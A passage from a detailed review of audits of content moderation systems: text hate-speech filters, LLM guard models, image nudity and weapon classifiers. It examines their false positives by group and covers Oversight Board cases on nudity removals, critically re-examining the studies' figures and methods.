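These figures are shares of each service's false positives, not error rates. Dialect made up only 1% of Google's false positives, but the service flagged so much other harmless text that this share is weak evidence of how it treats dialect. Perspective's zero for reclaimed slurs doesn't show that it recognises them, because it flagged most such sentences in HateCheck, and the readers in this audit may have classed similar cases as harmless slurs. Measuring the error rate for any of these types would require a test set of only that type.

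Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. Another 8% to 15% named the target with a coded or invented word that the filter apparently didn't recognize. The two readers agreed only moderately (about 0.6 after correcting for chance), and they judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not to be hateful. Some of the measured under-blocking, like some of the over-blocking, therefore comes from doubtful labels.

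### Tests of newer versions

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested a later OpenAI model, text-moderation-007, alongside Perspective and the services from Google and Clarifai. They ranked Google's service fairest and OpenAI's least fair, with the largest gaps on sexual orientation. This appears to reverse the first audit's ranking, but the two teams measured different things.

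One of their two measures was demographic parity, which compares the shares of comments flagged for groups *g* and *h*:

| *P*(flagged | *g*) − *P*(flagged | *h*) |

This measure ignores whether the comments are harmful, so a perfect filter fails it whenever people abuse one group more than another, while a filter that blocks everything passes. For their "always fair" comparison, the researchers used a program that assigned labels at random. Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the others did, so its good result is compatible with the over-blocking in the first audit. The second measure compared only comments with a similar attitude towards the group, but it also ignored the toxicity labels.

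Achara and Chhabra also had a language model paraphrase the comments. OpenAI's service then flagged only 35% of the political Reddit comments it had flagged in their original wording. The researchers checked 100 harmful comments from that set and found that 16 had become harmless in the paraphrase, so lost meaning explains only part of the drop, and the service was responding to particular words as well as to the comments' meaning.

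In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested OpenAI's successor model omni-moderation and the guard models Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled the posts, and the majority judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

Agreement between the systems and the communities was low, ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 after correction for chance. On the N-word, it was below zero for nearly every system. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Llama Guard largely assigned both reclaimed and derogatory posts to the hate category. Its written policy covers only content that demeans or dehumanises people, so flagging a friendly use is over-blocking.

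OpenAI's newer model often gave reclaimed uses of slurs raised scores for hate and harassment, but scored many derogatory uses of a common insult for women near zero for hate. The paper also reports labels and written explanations from this model, but it says the model returns only scores, so the scores are safer evidence. The sample is small and covers only three English words, but it shows that newer filters have not solved the problem of reclaimed slurs. Neither of these later studies covers Amazon's or Microsoft's service.

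### Guard models and training filters on web text

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked whether guard models treat mentions of some groups more harshly than the filters that clean training data do. They searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for sentences that mentioned a gender or a regional origin. They matched words such as nationalities and looked up named people in Wikidata, a public database, for their gender and country of birth.

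The researchers ran four training-data filters on each sentence: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, and two trained classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT. They then submitted each sentence as a user message to three guard models: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard can also return the label "controversial", which they counted as unsafe.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
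|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often. The paper concludes that all the filters did too, but only the sexual word list shows a large gap. The pattern for other groups is also less uniform than the paper claims. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than men, at 18.9% and 23.8%.

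These rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they do not measure how often a guard model flags mentions of transgender people on the web. Of 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents, each guard model marked only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe.

The selection could also have produced much of the gap. The sexual word list caught 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones, so the two groups of sentences differed in more than identity. Imagine a guard model that ignored identity and flagged 88.5% of sentences containing a word on that list and 1.3% of the rest. It would flag these shares of the two groups:

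Cisgender: 0.485 × 0.885 + 0.515 × 0.013 ≈ 43.6%

Transgender: 0.768 × 0.885 + 0.232 × 0.013 ≈ 68.3%

Those rates match Qwen3Guard's exactly. A similar calculation reproduces MD-Judge's rates, and for Llama Guard it can account for up to about three-quarters of the gap. Identity terms may still have affected the guard models' output, and a sexual word can appear in a harmless sentence about health. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the word "transgender" from that of nearby sexual vocabulary. Swapping the identity term within each sentence would have separated the two effects.

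The figures for Central America need even more care. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of mentions of the region, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The sample must contain more than 400 sentences, because the slur list flagged 0.2% of them, whereas the rates for Eastern Europe all fit a sample of just 63. A small sample therefore doesn't explain the high rate. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a word on the sexual list, and a few pornographic or escort sites that repeat the same advertisements could produce such uniformity. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for flag rates as if every sentence were independent, even when several came from one page. Until someone counts the separate pages and sites, the 95.9% is poor evidence about how Llama Guard treats Central Americans.

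### Agreement between guard models

The three guard models often disagreed about the same sentence. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

The guard models' policies partly explain why their verdicts differ. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's fell under representation and toxicity. Qwen3Guard's most frequent categories were non-violent crime, politically sensitive topics and sexual content. A developer who switches guard models therefore also changes which subjects users have trouble discussing.

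Stranisci and colleagues describe these guard-model verdicts as harms that the training filters missed. This assumes the guard models were right, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own annotation study. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and judged whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guard models flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

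The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so clear cases were under-represented. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, rather than to judge whether it broke a guard model's policy. The 91.3% therefore shouldn't be read as a false positive rate or as the share of all guard-model flags that are wrong. For example, the students wanted to keep a sentence advertising "call girls in Hyderabad" because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but a guard model with a rule against sexual services would be right to flag it. The students marked similar advertisements for removal because the advertisements treated women as commodities.

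The result also depends on how the researchers combined the two students' answers. The students agreed on 85% of them, or 0.46 after correcting for chance. If each wanted to remove about the same number of sentences, these figures imply that both would have removed about 9% of the 500 and at least one would have removed about 24%. A retention rate near 91% fits a rule that removes a sentence only when both students object. If one objection were enough, the rate would probably be closer to three-quarters. Most of the flagged sentences would still be kept, but the disagreement with the guard models would be smaller.

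### Conversation filters and isolated sentences

Developers train guard models mainly to judge what users ask a chatbot and what it replies, not sentences cut from web pages. One test sentence gives instructions for installing cracked software, including switching off the antivirus program. It could come from a piracy site or from an article warning about one, and a person reading the whole page would know which. WildGuard has the same difficulty with the social media posts in Chance and Chang's test, because it classifies requests as harmful or not and the posts request nothing. Chance and Chang caution that their results do not show that the systems fail at the jobs they were designed for.

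Tests on isolated text are relevant to operators who use guard models to clean training data or moderate posts, because the models then receive text in much the same form. These tests can also show which words make a model more likely to flag text that has little context. They are weaker evidence about refusals in a chatbot, where earlier messages and the request itself may make the purpose clear. To measure those refusals, a tester could put each sentence inside an ordinary request, such as one to translate or summarise it, and change only the group the sentence mentions.

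## Audits of image filters for nudity and weapons

An image filter can misread a garment, a face or a skin tone, just as a text filter can treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of abuse. To test for this, researchers and journalists have run harmless pictures through classifiers and counted how many were flagged. Most of these tests concern nudity, and their clearest finding is that several widely used classifiers flag women more often than men.

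### How nudity classifiers decide

Riccio, Curto and colleagues explain in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) that early nudity detectors calculated the share of an image's pixels that were skin-coloured and treated a high share as a sign of explicit content. The method was sensitive to lighting and skin colour, and it often misclassified people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies.

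*A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) uses a different ratio:

skin pixels in the face / all skin pixels

The face makes up most of a fully dressed person's visible skin but only a small part of a nude person's. The program classifies an image as nude if the face's share of visible skin is below 0.15. In five nude test images, that share was between about 0.03 and 0.10, so the program flagged all five. A swimmer in trunks would probably fall in the same range. Skin tone matters when the program identifies which pixels are skin. If it fails to detect darker skin, a rule based on the total amount of skin will miss nudity in pictures of darker-skinned people.

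Neural networks trained on labelled images later replaced these rules, and the labels don't always come from people. According to Riccio and colleagues, the developers of NudeNet first trained it on 160,000 images that an older Yahoo classifier had labelled, so it could have learned the older model's mistakes. Another version of NudeNet detects particular exposed body parts. If a policy forbids bare female breasts but allows bare male chests, this detector has to predict the person's sex before anyone can apply the rule.

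The filters from LAION and Stable Diffusion start from a CLIP embedding, which reflects the whole scene, including the face, the clothes and the furniture. Any of these can raise the score if it often appears in sexual images.

High overall accuracy can hide errors on particular kinds of pictures. LAION's filter was 98.2% accurate in the nudity test by Kim and colleagues, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of ordinary photographs. They still found that it misclassified bikini pictures, and they don't report separate figures for women and men.

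### Raciness scores

Google and Microsoft sell services that give images a raciness score, which estimates how sexually suggestive an image is, short of explicit nudity. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon for *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), a Guardian investigation with the Pulitzer Center. The pictures showed men and women in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involved partial nudity.

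One photograph, released by the US National Cancer Institute, showed a clinical breast examination. Google's service gave it the highest possible raciness rating, Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Google's service rated a picture of a pregnant belly "very likely to contain racy content", and Microsoft's classified it as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence. The reporters also compared a photograph of two women in underwear with one of two men in underwear. Microsoft's raciness score was 96% for the women and 14% for the men.

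Some of these results are worse than others. If the examination photograph shows a bare breast, "explicit nudity" is a fair label, and the mistake would come only if a website blocked the image without an exception for medicine. The label "explicitly sexual" is wrong under any ordinary policy. People don't agree on what counts as racy, and the researcher Abeba Birhane told the reporters that the idea differs between cultures. But a company that wants to limit suggestive pictures would have trouble defending an 82-point gap between women and men in underwear.

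Gianluca Mauro, one of the reporters, then tested Microsoft's service on photographs of himself. It gave him a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was held next to him. This was the investigation's closest approach to a controlled experiment, because the person stayed the same. It suggests that the service responded to the bra, regardless of who wore it. Such a model would still flag women far more often, since they are the ones who usually wear bras.

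The article gives scores for only a few of the hundreds of pictures and no error rate for the whole set, so it can't show how large the gap is in ordinary use. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women, but the article reports no counts from Microsoft to support this. Between June and July 2021, Microsoft also changed its demonstration page, which had let anyone drag in a picture, to require an account and some programming, which made outside tests harder.

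Google replied that it was still improving its classifiers. Amazon said that its service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and does not decide what is appropriate. This describes the product accurately, but a website can act on the labels automatically. The reporters suspected LinkedIn of doing something similar, because a post with the picture of the women got 8 views in an hour and one with the picture of the men got 655. Two posts are too few to show that a raciness score was the cause.

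Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that the training images had probably been labelled by straight men, who might associate a picture of a man exercising with fitness but see a picture of a woman exercising as racy. The scores may also reflect labellers from a more conservative culture. No one has checked either explanation against the companies' data, which are private.

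### Error rates by gender and age

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured the error rates that the newspaper investigation lacked. They tested three openly available classifiers:

- NSFW-CNN scores an image in five categories, including "neutral", "sexy" and "porn". The researchers counted an image as flagged if its "porn" score was above 0.7.
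- LAION's filter gives a single score, again with a threshold of 0.7. Its developers trained it on about 242,000 images.
- Stable Diffusion's filter applies its 17 built-in concept thresholds.

The photographs came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection gathered automatically from the web, and MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Annotators had already labelled the perceived gender and skin tone of the people in both collections and, for GCC, their perceived age. Leu and colleagues used only photographs in which everyone shared the attribute under study. They treated every photograph as harmless, so any flag counted as a false positive. The table gives the share of photographs flagged.

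| Classifier | Collection | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | GCC | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| NSFW-CNN | MS-COCO | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| LAION | GCC | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| LAION | MS-COCO | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | GCC | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | MS-COCO | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

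In GCC, a collection of web photographs, LAION's filter flagged nearly one in five pictures of women and fewer than one in a hundred of men. The exact ratio is uncertain because the published percentages account for only about 795 of the 834 GCC pictures it flagged, but even if all the missing pictures showed men, the men's rate would be only 1.2%. NSFW-CNN also flagged pictures of women several times as often as pictures of men in both GCC and MS-COCO. Stable Diffusion's filter, the only one of the three built into an image generator, had a modest gap on GCC and none on MS-COCO, so the paper's general claim about women holds less well for it.

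As a control, the researchers used 11,685 photographs without people. LAION's filter flagged one of them, NSFW-CNN flagged 10 and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 131. The paper gives NSFW-CNN's rate on this set as 0.397%, but 10 out of 11,685 is 0.09%, and the rate and average-score columns appear to be swapped. The paper also describes NSFW-CNN's error rates on MS-COCO and the control set as similar, but with the corrected rate, the classifier flagged photographs of people about five times as often.

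Some of the pictures flagged in GCC were probably not clear mistakes. Nobody checked each image against a written policy, and Leu and colleagues mention that some had a more sexually explicit tone. If the web contains more suggestive pictures of women than of men, an accurate filter would also flag more women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives two explanations for the large number of women among the sexual images its training filter removed: the data contained more sexualised images of women, and the filter may have learnt a bias. The results for MS-COCO, which contains everyday scenes, are better evidence of bias. LAION's filter still flagged women there more than six times as often as men. Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features associated with femininity.

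The age figures cover only GCC:

| Classifier | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LAION | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

According to the paper's text, LAION's filter made most errors on children, but in its table errors peak at ages 15 to 29. The table is probably right, because its percentages match whole numbers of pictures (9 of 745 children and 312 of 2,535 young people). Many of the flagged children were babies with no clothes or only a nappy. A service might reasonably hold such pictures for review, so some of these flags would be correct under a stricter policy. The group aged 65 and over had only 223 photographs, too few for the zeros to mean much.

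### What the pixel maps show

Leu and colleagues also made heat maps showing which parts of each image most influenced the result. For the two filters based on CLIP, they used RISE, which hides random regions of an image many times and records how the output changes. For NSFW-CNN, they used Grad-CAM, which produces a similar map from the network's internal calculations.

With LAION's filter, the most important pixels were on the face in almost every picture. In one photograph of a woman next to a man who was showing much more skin, they were on her face. The researchers conclude that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's bare torsos. NSFW-CNN often flagged people eating, close-ups of hands and women's faces. The researchers could not tell whether open mouths, close framing or visible skin was responsible.

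Stable Diffusion's filter made a different mistake, flagging sausages, bananas and doughnuts. For doughnuts, the map centred on the hole, and in images of people eating, it highlighted the food more than the mouth. Some of the 17 secret concepts may therefore lie close to images of simple shapes, which would also explain why this filter flagged more than 1% of photographs with nobody in them.

The maps suggest causes for individual errors, but the paper doesn't count how often each pattern occurs. Hiding a face also removes the expression along with the apparent gender, and makes the picture look unnatural. A stronger test would replace the woman's face with a man's, leave everything else unchanged and compare the scores.

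The audit did not measure how much pornography each classifier missed, partly because reliable labelled collections are scarce and partly because downloading such material raises ethical problems. NSFW-CNN may therefore have a low false positive rate because it is accurate or merely because it flags very little. The audit also tested the classifiers on real photographs, so their error rates in an image generator could be quite different. Qu and colleagues found that NudeNet and LAION's filter, both trained only on real images, did worse on AI-generated ones, which are often painterly or arranged in grids.

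### Painted nudes

Men and women dress differently, which complicates any comparison between photographs of them. Riccio and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by testing nudes. They ran NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and the dating app Bumble's Private Detector on 3,173 works tagged as male or female nudes on WikiArt, an online art collection.

NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of both. These gaps are proportionally much smaller than the gap LAION's filter showed on ordinary photographs. One possible explanation is that a classifier relies on gender mainly when a picture contains no nudity to detect, though the comparison is loose because the classifiers differ. The collection had four times as many female nudes as male ones, which helps explain why 75 of the 81 works that all three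 classifiers flagged (93%) included a female body.

The classifiers did worse on 143 contemporary works that social media companies had removed. They flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of these, perhaps because two-thirds were photographs or photorealistic drawings. Private Detector let through the most art, but it was no better than the others at recognising art. It was more permissive about nudity in general, and missed 28% of a set of pornographic images, compared with about 5% for each of the others.

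Whether flagging a painting is an error depends on the policy. Riccio and colleagues assume that social media should allow artistic nudity. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of general-purpose AI models as moderators, uses a policy with a separate label for non-sexual nudity that explicitly covers artistic pictures, so a moderator following it should label a painted nude. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that one image generator moderated 83% of prompts for artistic nudity. Prompts that avoided the word "nude" were more likely to produce a picture, which suggests that the wording caused much of the blocking.

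### The dispute over skin tone

All three classifiers in the audit by Leu and colleagues made more mistakes on people with lighter skin, in both collections, although critics of content moderation often say that it over-blocks people with darker skin.

The darker-skin rates are based on few flagged pictures. In GCC, NSFW-CNN flagged one picture of darker-skinned people, LAION's filter flagged 20 and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 17. In MS-COCO, the counts were 3, 16 and 10. NSFW-CNN's counts are too small to say much about that filter, but if the pictures are independent of each other, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps for the other two.

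The paper doesn't break down the results by gender and skin tone together, so a difference in the share of women between the lighter- and darker-skinned groups could explain part of the gap. Based on the error rates for women and men, women would have to make up about 43% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people and only 7% of those of darker-skinned people to explain the whole gap for LAION's filter on GCC, which seems unlikely. Stable Diffusion's filter also flagged lighter-skinned people about twice as often on MS-COCO, where it flagged women and men at similar rates, so gender can't explain that result. Clothing, close-ups or food still could, given the filter's reaction to sausages and doughnuts.

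The evidence for the opposite claim is weaker. Marshall (2021), in *Algorithmic Misogynoir in Content Moderation Practice*, argues that moderation suppresses Black women's opinions and experiences and removes their communications without warning ("misogynoir" is racist misogyny against Black women). The paper covers moderation in general and does not measure an image filter's error rates. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which studies the models that developers use to score generated images, warns that NSFW classifiers "may disproportionately flag certain identities or bodies", but this is a caution about its own method, not a finding.

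Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a filter for bias in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. They generated 26,400 pictures of Asian, Black and white women and men with two versions of Stable Diffusion and ran an NSFW detector on them. They wanted to learn how the generator sexualises people, and noticed that it often gave women bare shoulders and low necklines regardless of the prompt. If the detector flags one group more often, the experiment can't show whether the detector is biased or the generator drew that group with less clothing.

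Training data could push a filter in either direction. What matters is how common a skin tone *s* is among the sexual training images compared with the harmless ones:

*R*(*s*) = *P*(*s* | sexual) / *P*(*s* | harmless)

If *R* is above 1, a classifier can learn to treat that skin tone as weak evidence of sexual content. Text classifiers learn to flag the word "gay" through the same mechanism.

If 12% of the people in the harmless images have darker skin and only 5% of those in the sexual images do, *R* is 0.05 / 0.12, or about 0.4, for darker skin and 0.95 / 0.88, or about 1.1, for lighter skin. The filter would then raise more false alarms about lighter-skinned people. The 12% figure is realistic. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), annotators labelled 61.0% of the people in MS-COCO as lighter-skinned and 8.1% as darker-skinned, so about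 12% of those given either label were darker-skinned. If 24% of the people in the sexual images have darker skin instead, *R* is 2 for darker skin and about 0.9 for lighter skin, and the filter would raise more false alarms about darker-skinned people. The harmless images are the same in both cases, so counting the darker-skinned people in a data set can't predict who gets over-blocked.

The data behind image generators shows hints of both patterns. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that when prompts for sexual images did not mention race, models mostly drew white or Asian people, very likely because of their training data. That fits the result of Leu and colleagues. But Doh and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. A filter trained on such captions could learn to treat Latina women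 as a sign of pornography, whatever their skin tone. Neither finding is about the filters' own training data.

A filter that treats lighter skin as a sign of nudity will tend to raise fewer false alarms for people with darker skin, but also to miss more real nudity, including intimate pictures shared without consent. Leu and colleagues could not test for this because they did not measure misses. The best evidence so far is that three open classifiers wrongly block ordinary photographs somewhat more often when the person has lighter skin. This is weak evidence about commercial services, whose training data may be different.

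### Traditional dress

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how image filters treat traditional dress. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) comes closest, but it tests whether AI models know the cultural significance of items such as the Indonesian sarong. In one example, a model fails because it suggests using a sarong as a beach towel. A model could pass this test and still block photographs of people wearing sarongs, or fail it and allow them.

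A rule based on the amount of visible skin would wrongly penalise clothing that leaves the midriff, shoulders or chest bare, even where people wear it to work or to ceremonies. Mauro's bra test suggests that a classifier can also react to the garment itself. A filter could learn to flag a type of dress that appears in its training data mostly in sexualised pictures, or to treat it as harmless if it appears mostly in wedding or travel photographs. Clothing that covers most of the body might trigger fewer false alarms than Western summer clothes.

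So far, the claim that nudity filters over-block traditional dress rests on individual cases and on inference from other kinds of clothing. A tester could check it by photographing the same people in traditional dress and in Western clothes that expose the same amount of skin, with the same pose and background. People from the community would need to judge whether each picture was ordinary there.

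### A thermometer labelled as a gun

For violence, the best-known example dates from April 2020, when the pandemic had made hand-held thermometers common. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes two tests of Google's image-labelling service. In the first, the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". Because the two photographs also differed in other ways, AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, ran a second test with a single picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. The service again returned "gun", but the label changed to "monocular" when a salmon-coloured overlay was added to the hand.

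The overlay test is better than the comparison of two people because the thermometer, grip and background stayed the same. But an overlay also changes contrast and texture, so the edited hand is not equivalent to a real light-skinned hand. One changed label is also little evidence of how often this happens. Agathe Balayn, who studied bias in automated systems at Delft University of Technology, tried several other images and thought the example might be a case of "inaccuracy without a statistical bias". She added that nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing.

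Google's Tracy Frey called the result "unacceptable" and apologised. She said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. By 6 April, the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. Google had adjusted the confidence scores. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, a later AlgorithmWatch report, explains that the service now shows the label only when the confidence score is very high. It concludes that Google had yet to address the root cause.

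Requiring more certainty works like raising a threshold, so the service will also miss more real guns. If images of darker hands still get higher "gun" scores than images of lighter ones, they will account for a disproportionate share of the remaining errors.

AlgorithmWatch suggests that Google's training images probably showed dark-skinned people more often in violent scenes. This is plausible, and a similar skew could affect a nudity filter, but the data are not public. If the explanation is right, the same service could flag people with darker skin more often for weapons and people with lighter skin more often for nudity, so a result for one category is not evidence about the other.

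### Newer vision-language moderators

Many newer image filters are guard models built on vision-language models. In 2025 Google released one of these, ShieldGemma 2. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and with LlavaGuard on about 500 images for each type of harm. About 32% of the images in the violence test were harmful. From this and the published precision and recall, one can work out the false positive rates:

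| Moderator | Violence, false positive rate | Violence, recall | Sexual content, false positive rate | Sexual content, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 10% | 90% | 8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% | 29% | 98% |
| LlavaGuard | 71% | 100% | 31% | 99% |

On Google's test set, GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard caught every violent image but also flagged about seven in ten of the harmless ones. The harmless images were probably hard cases, because Google generated the set to probe its own policy. The comparison also favours Google's model, ShieldGemma 2, which was trained on that policy with images from a similar process. On UnsafeBench images that Google relabelled, the false positive rates for violence were 4% for ShieldGemma 2, 38% for GPT-4o mini and 60% for LlavaGuard. Both tests show that a generally capable moderator can still badly over-block violence.

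Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) report in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that current image moderators miss much of the harmful content image generators produce, although most of what the moderators flag is harmful.

A written policy could prevent some of the errors found in the older audits. ShieldGemma 2's default rule forbids "explicit or graphic sexual acts", with erotic nudity as one example, and its instructions require the model to stick to the policy's wording, so images of a breast examination, a pregnant belly or a bra should pass. The paper's main results don't show whether the model applies the rule equally to women and men, because they are broken down by type of harm and not by who is pictured. No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run Leu and colleagues' tests on vision-language moderators.

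Google's training method gives some reasons to run such a test. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the training images, so any cultural bias in its judgements could have passed into the filter. The team also generated pictures by combining a topic with a place, a style and other details. One published example combines terrorism, firearms and Africa to request a painting of a man firing an AK-47 in a market in Marrakech. Varying the place should help if the training set has as many harmless pictures of Marrakech as violent ones, but otherwise the model could learn to treat a North African market as a sign of danger.

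## Reported cases from platforms and image generators

A platform's filter can remove a harmless post for two different reasons. It may misapply a rule and block something the written policy allows, or it may correctly apply a culturally narrow rule and block something ordinary in one culture. Error-rate tests take the policy as given, so they count a misapplied rule as a false positive and a narrow rule as a success. Documented cases show both problems, as well as what happens when users appeal, which no audit of a classifier can test.

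### Breast cancer photographs in Brazil

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture, titled in Portuguese, for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier detected the post and removed it without human review. The user appealed to Facebook, Instagram's owner, which had fewer reviewers than usual because of the pandemic, and then to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to rule on such disputes.

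Facebook's Community Standards allowed the post because they listed breast cancer awareness as an exception to the ban on female nipples. But the removal notice quoted Instagram's guidelines, which mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not breast cancer awareness. A user who read only the rule in the notice would have thought the removal was correct. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the image.

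Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board took the case, and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, partly because the post had been missing for the whole campaign. It told Facebook to improve its detection of text on images, tell users when software had made a decision, and let them appeal to a person in certain cases.

In July 2021, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that year, deployed better text detection. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that in 30 days of early 2023 the change sent 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. Reviewers may still have removed some of those posts, but the figure suggests that the Brazilian post was one of many.

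Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021) had told the Board in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* that the removal was "not an isolated incident". They blamed the policy, which removes nudity by default and allows few exceptions. This complicates the label "misread rule", because a company that writes such a rule and enforces it automatically can expect mistakes like this one. The software has to detect both a nipple and the reason it is shown, and that reason may be in a caption, in another language or nowhere in the picture.

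### Bare-chested Indigenous women

In June 2025 the Board ruled on four posts together. The table is drawn from the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*.

| Picture | Who posted it | What Meta did | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Himba women, Namibia | Apparently a tourist | A classifier removed it, and a human reviewer rejected the appeal | Restore |
| Himba people dancing (video) | A private user | A classifier flagged it twice, a reviewer removed it, and another review upheld the removal | Restore |
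| Yanomami women, Brazil | A political party | A reviewer removed it, and Meta restored it after the party reached a personal contact at the company | Leave up |
| A Karo woman from Ethiopia, illustrating a story about Maya parenting | A German newspaper | Two reviewers found a violation, but Meta let it stay after extra review | Remove |

Human review, the usual remedy for a misapplied rule, did not change the outcome for the Himba posts because the classifier and the reviewers had all applied the published rule correctly. The rule bans "visible female nipples" except in listed contexts such as breastfeeding, protest and medicine, and Indigenous custom is not listed.

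Meta's confidential guidelines contain an exception that lets its policy specialists allow nudity that is socially acceptable in the group shown. Ordinary reviewers can't apply the exception, and Meta doesn't instruct them to escalate posts that might qualify. The two posts that stayed up came from accounts in "cross-check", a programme that gives selected accounts extra layers of review. Meta acknowledged to the Board that this way of granting exceptions can lead to unequal enforcement. The Board found that the Himba removals were wrong under the confidential guidelines, although they were correct under the published rule.

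In its defence, Meta said it saw no sign that the Himba women had agreed to have their pictures shared, and it thought people might sexualise them. The worry is reasonable, since none of the four posts appears to have come from the women pictured. The Board answered that two of the women were looking into the camera at close range, that other photographs showed them with the person who posted, and that the dance looked like a public performance.

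The Karo picture shows why training a filter to recognise and allow Karo dress would not be enough. A majority of the Board ordered the picture's removal because the newspaper had used it to illustrate a people with no tradition of nudity, which misrepresented the woman's own culture. A minority thought this was a minor mistake by a third party. Such a filter would have left the picture up, in line with the minority's view. It could have reached the majority's decision only by comparing the picture with the article.

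The Board recommended that Meta publish the exception but still let only specialists apply it. The exception would help future users only if their posts reached those specialists, so the Board suggested that ordinary reviewers look for clues such as hashtags, location tags, body paint and ceremonial objects. Meta agreed to restore the Himba posts in *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025). As of August 2025, it was still "assessing feasibility" of publishing the exception.

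On 15 April 2015, Brazil's culture ministry posted a 1909 photograph of two Botocudo Indigenous people on its Facebook page to advertise an exhibition. By the next morning, Facebook had blocked the photograph, citing its internal rules in a notice. Leal (2015), reporting for the state news agency Agência Brasil, wrote that the culture minister, Juca Ferreira, had decided to sue. The notice suggests that Facebook applied a narrow rule correctly rather than misreading it, but it doesn't establish whether software or a person applied the rule.

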